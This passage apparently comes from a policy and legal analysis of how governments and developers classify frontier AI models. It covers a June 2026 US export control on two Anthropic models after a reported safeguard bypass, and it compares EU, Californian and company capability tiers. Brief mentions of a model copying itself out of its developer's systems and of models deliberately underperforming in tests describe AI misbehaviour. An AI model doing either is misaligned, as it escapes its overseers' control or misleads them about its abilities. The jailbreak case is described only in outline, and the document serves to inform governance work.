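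Section 5 of the order preserves the authority that other laws give to government departments. Wilson Sonsini notes that the bar on licensing does not address export controls, and the firm considers covered frontier models strong candidates for those controls. A designation meant for voluntary review could therefore also identify models for compulsory restrictions.

When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, Anthropic had recently faced such restrictions. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models were still unavailable on 24 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

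OpenAI contrasted its own voluntary step with Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). But it also called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability" and said the arrangement should not become the long-term default. A company that complies because it expects a faster release is choosing to comply, but partly because of what the government might do otherwise.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That description fits the GPT-5.6 launch if the government could have blocked individual customers, but it is harder to establish for the finished framework, whose terms are secret. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

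The government's other actions against Anthropic are only indirect evidence of what could happen to a developer that declines a review. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Department moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that those steps followed a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, not testing. One court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. A developer deciding whether to decline a review would reasonably conclude that the administration is willing to use its powers against an AI company, and that a court might take months to intervene.

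A developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision about its model can stay out of the framework, but it currently has no formal way to contest the decision and no assurance that the government won't interfere with the release. Congress could resolve this uncertainty by enacting a legal duty and a right of appeal. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems.

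## The June 2026 export control on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad, to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first known case of the government using export controls to restrict particular AI models. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, whereas the review offered under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

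### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. According to Dawn, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and this led to the export control. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its warning was harder to dismiss than one from a rival.

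Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its main requirement was that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States.

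The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs an export licence for a stated item. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually to restrict sales to specific buyers, but the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented.

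Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But Anthropic's explanation is credible for Fable 5, because many people used the model through other companies' software, so Anthropic could not see who they were.

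### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. On 12 June it said that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fuller account, added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

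The government thought the danger was much greater. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports an administration official as saying that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement on 12 June.

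In his letter, Lutnick instead cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services, without giving the facts behind that finding. Gizmodo pointed out that he did not mention cybersecurity.

Anthropic's account has more public evidence behind it, since the company named the models it compared, while the government does not appear to have published any test results. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation handles such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If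 so, the government's own testers rated the safeguards more highly than the order implied, although strong safeguards can still have a gap.

Anthropic's comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had already obtained from Fable 5, so it can't show what an attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further.

### The exemption for Mythos 5

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US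 releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards.

This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who received the models. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards revealed little about the risk from Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5's partners. Semafor reports that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits the military intelligence ground better than the bypass does. The government could address it with a list of approved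 organisations, which would not work for a product that Anthropic sells to everyone.

### What changed before the withdrawal

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is when a controlled item reaches someone who should not have it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

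By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sent those requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The company had also made several commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
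- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The law firm Steptoe described such commitments as conditions of Fable 5's return, while Anthropic presented them partly as a continuation of earlier work. Lutnick cited the company's promise to cooperate on standards and releases when he granted the exemption, so the commitments probably mattered as well as the classifier. The official had told Axios that the government needed to strengthen its own systems, but it is unclear whether it had finished doing so.

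Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Developers would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would have given both sides the same questions to test, though it would not have settled the argument with Sacks, who disagreed about what the technique made possible.

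Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to the remaining American and foreign partners in Project Glasswing.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on one provision of a statute and one of the regulations, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

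- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the department place interim controls on new or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain or benefit from an item. The countries include China, Russia and Venezuela.

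Four House members from both parties questioned the procedure in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that another part of section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He explained that an is-informed letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That leaves the question about section 4817 unanswered. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a reply to the four members.

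### Whether a model is controlled technology

The statute defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or another technology. A model's weights fit this definition best, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A January 2025 Biden administration rule would have controlled the weights of some models, but the Trump administration abandoned it.

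Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also didn't identify which controlled items someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered another theory, that the controlled technology is a model's output. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks, that answer might count as information necessary to develop the tool. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted whole models and did not mention particular outputs. The theory might support a rule against dangerous answers, but it is a weak reason to stop a French lawyer from using Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

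### Whether remote access is an export

Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer in San Francisco a copy of controlled weights, the law could treat this as an export to Canada. If the engineer only typed a question into Fable 5, the weights would stay on the company's servers and the engineer would receive only the answer.

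The bureau's earlier statements suggest that the second case is not an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

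The government's best reply is based on distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. If a rival can reproduce much of a model from enough of its answers, giving that rival access begins to resemble transferring the model.

Harvard Law Review answers this with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code, the version that runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make every conversation with Fable 5 a deemed export. The comparison isn't exact, since distillation can copy a model's abilities without recovering its weights, but it suggests that the department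 would need a new rule to cover access.

Anthropic might also have argued that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible, but it seems weaker than the one about access. Millions of people could use Fable 5 but none received a copy, which makes access look unlike an export but also makes the model look unlike published software.

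The department's authority was therefore strongest over employees who could handle the weights and much weaker over ordinary customers, who made up nearly all of those affected.

### A worldwide rule about military intelligence

The military intelligence provision covers users from a defined set of countries, but the licence requirement covered foreigners of every nationality, including, for example, Canadian software developers.

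The department could argue that a narrower rule would have been easy to evade. Someone working for Chinese intelligence could use an account in Canada or Germany, and Anthropic could not reliably tell that person from other users. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

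The argument about evasion would also justify restricting Americans, which the letter did not do, because a foreign agent could use an American's account just as easily. The department might have defended the wider reach under section 4817, which concerns a technology's importance to national security and not only who might receive it. But that would have reopened the questions of whether a model is technology and whether access to it is an export.

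Other laws might not have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency powers law that authorizes such sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could instead publish a temporary export category with technical criteria, so that every developer would know which models it covers.

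### Staff, customers and defenders

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the models along with everyone else. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's exemption solved this for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, but they first had to find out where they were using the suspended models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check internal tools and automated agents, including software that automatically adopts the newest model. Companies also had to consider foreign employees who used a model indirectly, such as an engineer in Poland whose coding tool sent requests to Fable 5.

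The control also took a defensive tool away from security teams. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The June exemption helped American institutions first, and European officials and other allies complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic's position in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Their expertise gives the appeal some weight, but some of their employers wanted to use the models. Nvidia, for instance, was a Glasswing partner. There is no public evidence that the appeal influenced the exemption or the withdrawal.

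### The lawsuit and the bill on remote access

Anthropic negotiated over the control and did not sue. On 23 June, one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and they could no longer use Fable 5. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

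Legion LegalTech claimed that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to AI models in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block.

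Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case therefore left open whether access to a model is an export. A challenge to a future control could also end without a ruling if the department lifts the control before a court decides.

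Congress has considered giving the department this power explicitly. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending on 30 June. It would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this authority. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

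Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He also warned, according to S&P Global, that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer stays outside the executive order's process. That warning gives developers a reason to join the voluntary review even if a court might eventually reject the June letter's legal basis.

### Whether Anthropic's label led to the control

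The Commerce Department restricted the only two models that Anthropic had designated as Covered Models. This is weak evidence that the designation caused the control, because the two models were also Anthropic's newest and most capable releases, and Amazon's report concerned one of them.

In the published passages of the 12 June letter, Lutnick names the models and does not cite Anthropic's designation. The 26 June letter uses the term "Covered Models". The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes Lutnick as saying he could adjust the licence requirements "on the Covered Models, should circumstances change". The term was probably shorthand for the two models that needed a licence, since official letters often define such terms for their own use. The quoted passages don't show that Lutnick was adopting Anthropic's class.

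Anthropic's public warnings probably mattered more than its contractual label. It had withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, and described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model with safeguards. After that, a report that someone could get around those safeguards would alarm officials more than the same report about an ordinary model. "Mythos" had also become a reference point in Washington, where a source said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted because of its "Mythos-like" capability. This is an inference from the sequence of events, not something Lutnick wrote.

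Some commentators suspected a political motive. Just Security noted speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic, which the Defense Department had already labelled a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the control by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with the company, which added to the suspicion. But hostility toward Anthropic doesn't by itself explain why the Commerce Department negotiated almost daily and withdrew the control within three weeks, or why the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month.

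## Legal classes of frontier model in the European Union and US states

The European Union and some US states have written classes of frontier model into law. Whether a model falls into one of these classes depends first on how much computing its developer used to train it, so the developer can usually tell in advance whether a law will apply. Developers can't predict this for the NSA's test, which is classified. The developer of a model in a legal class has to decide for itself which levels of ability count as dangerous, and California can penalise a large developer that ignores the levels it set.

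### The EU's systemic-risk class

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act applies stricter rules to the most advanced of these, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the risk that these models' abilities will cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security.

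A model can enter the class in two ways:

- **High-impact capabilities.** The model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it.
- **Designation.** The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that the model has equivalent abilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Its criteria include benchmark results and the number of users.

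The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25. The Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission also says it expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to change as the best models improve. A model could therefore use more than 10^25 FLOP, and so be presumed high-impact, but still fall behind the most advanced models, which would give its developer grounds to contest the classification.

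The Act also has a separate category of "high-risk AI systems", which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The EU has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

### A worked estimate of training compute

A FLOP is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form similar to scientific notation. The Act's definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not the number per second.

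For many large language models, developers can estimate this total from the number of parameters (the learned numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 arises because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the model. An invented model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need:

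6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is three times the EU threshold but less than a third of California's, which is 10^26.

The developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the average share of that speed it achieved. With 10,000 chips running for 90 days at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, the total is:

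10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. This margin matters only near the threshold. A developer that reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP might have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which would put the model in the class.

Developers also have to decide which computing to count. The Commission's guidelines count fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even data the developer later discards. They exclude safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer distilled into a smaller one.

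### Notifying the Commission and contesting the class

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. For example, a company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations would have to notify the Commission before it had a model to test.

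When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to provide the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores well below those of the best models. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission classifies a model by the risks it would pose without them. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model leaves the class, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

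Under Article 52, a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, though it can withhold trade secrets.

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would therefore probably count as one model, since Anthropic built both from the same underlying model.

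The Act is harder to apply to models with restricted access. Its main duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for commercial distribution or use, even free of charge. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS had little doubt that Claude Mythos Preview would qualify for the class. But it was unsure whether the Act would apply to a model that was unavailable in the EU, even if someone used it to attack computers there.

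### Duties, fines and the first inquiries

Article 55 gives developers of systemic-risk models four extra duties:

- They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- They must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Commission thinks this includes theft of the model's parameters, or a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems.
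- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is:

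0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The European Commission can also demand access to a model for testing, order the developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market. It has said it will begin with informal discussions, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and use its formal powers when these are not enough.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.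 The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such inquiries are an early stage of enforcement. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission has to give the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response.

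Customers that build AI products on a model can also start a case by complaining to the European Commission if they think the developer has broken its duties, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

### How the Code of Practice adds capability tiers

The EU AI Act doesn't divide its systemic-risk class into levels, so developers have the same four basic duties for a model that can break into hardened networks as for one that can't. However, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that sign its safety chapter to define their own risk tiers.

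Signatories must define the tiers by what a model can do and make them measurable. They can also consider other evidence, such as estimates of the resulting harm. The Code covers four main risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and CBRN weapons. According to CMS, signatories can place a model on the EU market only if they judge its systemic risk acceptable.

Whether a signatory needs tiers therefore depends on training compute, while a model's tier depends on its abilities. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission says most relevant developers have signed it.

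OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, has three such tiers for cyberattacks, for example, and three for biological and chemical weapons. It is both the company's public summary of its safety framework under the Code and its official framework under California law. Tiers 2 and 3 match High and Critical in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, in places almost word for word, so GPT-6 Astra seems to belong in Tier 3 for cyberattacks. Tier 1 covers less capable models, such as those that give practical help with known attack methods or add little to public information about weapons.

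The legal requirements also widened the range of risks that OpenAI covers. It had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its governance framework includes the closely related risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI has not described any tiers for this risk, so there is no stated level of ability at which it would have to act. The company calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model.

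OpenAI's new framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The new framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, the same figures as in California's law.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

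SB 53 replaces the training-cost test in SB 1047 with a revenue test. Most of its demanding duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These duties do not apply to a small laboratory that has borrowed a lot of computing power, even if its model is as dangerous as a large company's.

A large frontier developer must:

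- publish a safety framework, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and review it every year;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases the model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report serious risks. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

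New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^25, as a presumption | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million for the main duties | More than $500 million |
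| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

CMS called California's maximum penalty "hardly a major disincentive". A single $1 million penalty would be only 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A developer might still prefer to avoid a public lawsuit from the state's attorney general, especially one that exposed internal safety documents.

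In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law based on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The institute described the state measures as "recent and pending". California and New York had already enacted theirs, so the Illinois bill was probably the pending one.

Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. OpenAI's proposal and the draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan could each lead to a single national system, but neither would affect duties under state law unless Congress enacted it. President Trump opposed separate state AI laws in an executive order in December 2025, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

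### When a voluntary tier becomes enforceable

A capability tier becomes enforceable in California when a large frontier developer includes it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. Three duties in the law have this effect:

1. **The duty to publish.** The developer must have a framework and describe its thresholds. It can choose the thresholds but can't avoid the duty by having none.
2. **The duty to follow the framework.** The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to do what its framework commits it to do.
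3. **The duty not to mislead.** The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The duty not to mislead also applies to promises and claims outside the framework. If a company falsely claimed in a system card that it had tested a model for biological weapons risk, it could be breaking the law even if the framework didn't require the test.

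The EU enforces tiers less directly. Developers can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under Article 55, and breaking a commitment in it does not automatically violate the Act. But a signatory that ignored its own tiers could no longer rely on the Code to show compliance and would have to prove that it had met its duties by other adequate means. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine for a developer that has carried out its commitments.

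### What California could enforce against OpenAI

OpenAI commits in its governance framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. How far California could enforce this promise would depend on the facts, as three invented cases show:

- OpenAI's reviewers conclude in writing that the remaining risk from a Tier 3 cyber model is unacceptable, but its leadership releases the model without further safeguards. The attorney general would have a strong case that OpenAI had broken its framework.
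- The reviewers find the risk acceptable on thin evidence. This case would be much weaker, because the framework allows "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".
- OpenAI skips its tests before release and then tells the public that it followed its framework. It would probably have broken both the duty to follow the framework and the duty not to mislead.

OpenAI's procedural promises would be easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether the company kept them without judging how dangerous a model is. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risk acceptable, to review the framework at least every 12 months, and to decide every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need an update.

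OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. One is the commitment to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The governance framework has no such rule and allows development to continue when the remaining risk is acceptable.

California therefore probably couldn't penalise OpenAI just for breaking the halt rule, though it might act over a misleading public statement about the rule. But the governance framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, and a court might treat those details as part of the legal commitment.

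This arrangement gives developers a reason to make modest promises in the legal document and more ambitious ones elsewhere. Developers can also change the legal document. OpenAI says it will publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days after making them. A developer could therefore raise a threshold shortly before a release and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic revised its CB-2 weapons threshold two weeks before it released Mythos 5. A similar change to a framework under SB 53 would be lawful if the company published it honestly and on time.

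### Compute as a measure of danger

The main objection to these laws is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Pinsent Masons raised it in connection with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model with relatively little computing power. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that comes to about a third of the EU threshold:

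6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Distillation causes a similar problem because developers need not count the compute used to build the parent model. A small model could therefore inherit much of a dangerous model's ability and stay below the threshold. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that accompany its rules, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's abilities and risks, but compute is becoming a less reliable predictor as training methods improve.

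The best defense of using training compute is that regulators have the figure before anyone can test the model. The figure is also harder to dispute than a capability finding. Experts disagreed about whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, but they could settle most arguments about compute with a developer's hardware records. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests also can't change how much compute its developer used to train it.

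*Training compute thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs and the need for standard methods. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and abilities, but considers it the most suitable starting point for now.

The reply is convincing as long as compute only determines which developers must look for dangerous abilities. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, and in the EU can contest the classification. Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is a more serious error. The Commission can correct this by designating the model, but California has no equivalent power. SB 53 would not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous, until the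 legislature changed the definition.

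## How the designations compare

The EU and California classes start from a number that a developer can calculate in advance, rather than from a judgement about what a model can do or who might get hold of it, as the other designations do.

| Designation | Trigger | Evidence | Decider | Scope | Consequence | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Covered Model | "Substantial step up" and elevated misuse risk | No named test or score | Anthropic; person or body not stated | Listed models, on every platform | 30-day data retention by default | No published rule |
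| OpenAI Critical (cybersecurity) | Unaided zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or novel end-to-end attacks | OpenAI's tests and expert trials, plus outside tests | OpenAI's leadership, advised by a safety group | One model at a time, from development onwards | Safeguards during development and at release | Safeguards may drop if a rival releases a similar model |
| Anthropic CB-1 and CB-2 | Help for people with basic training, or a substitute for scarce experts | Knowledge tests, red-teaming, planning exercises | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chemical and biological weapons | Classifiers and security, with wider blocking planned at CB-2 | Last described in 2023 |
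| OpenAI High (biology and chemistry) | Help for novices with known threats | Tests; precaution if they are inconclusive | As for Critical | One model at a time | Misuse safeguards before release | As for Critical |
| Google CCL | Ability that could add harm "at severe scale" | Early warning tests and expert judgement | An unnamed "governance function" accepts the remaining risk | New frontier models and much-improved versions | Safety case before external release | Google can revise alert thresholds |
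| US covered frontier model | Classified cyber threshold | Classified benchmark | Director of the NSA | Cyber ability only | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No procedure |
| June 2026 export control | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Unpublished government evaluation | Commerce Secretary | Two named models, all foreign users | Export licence | Government withdrew it after 18 days |
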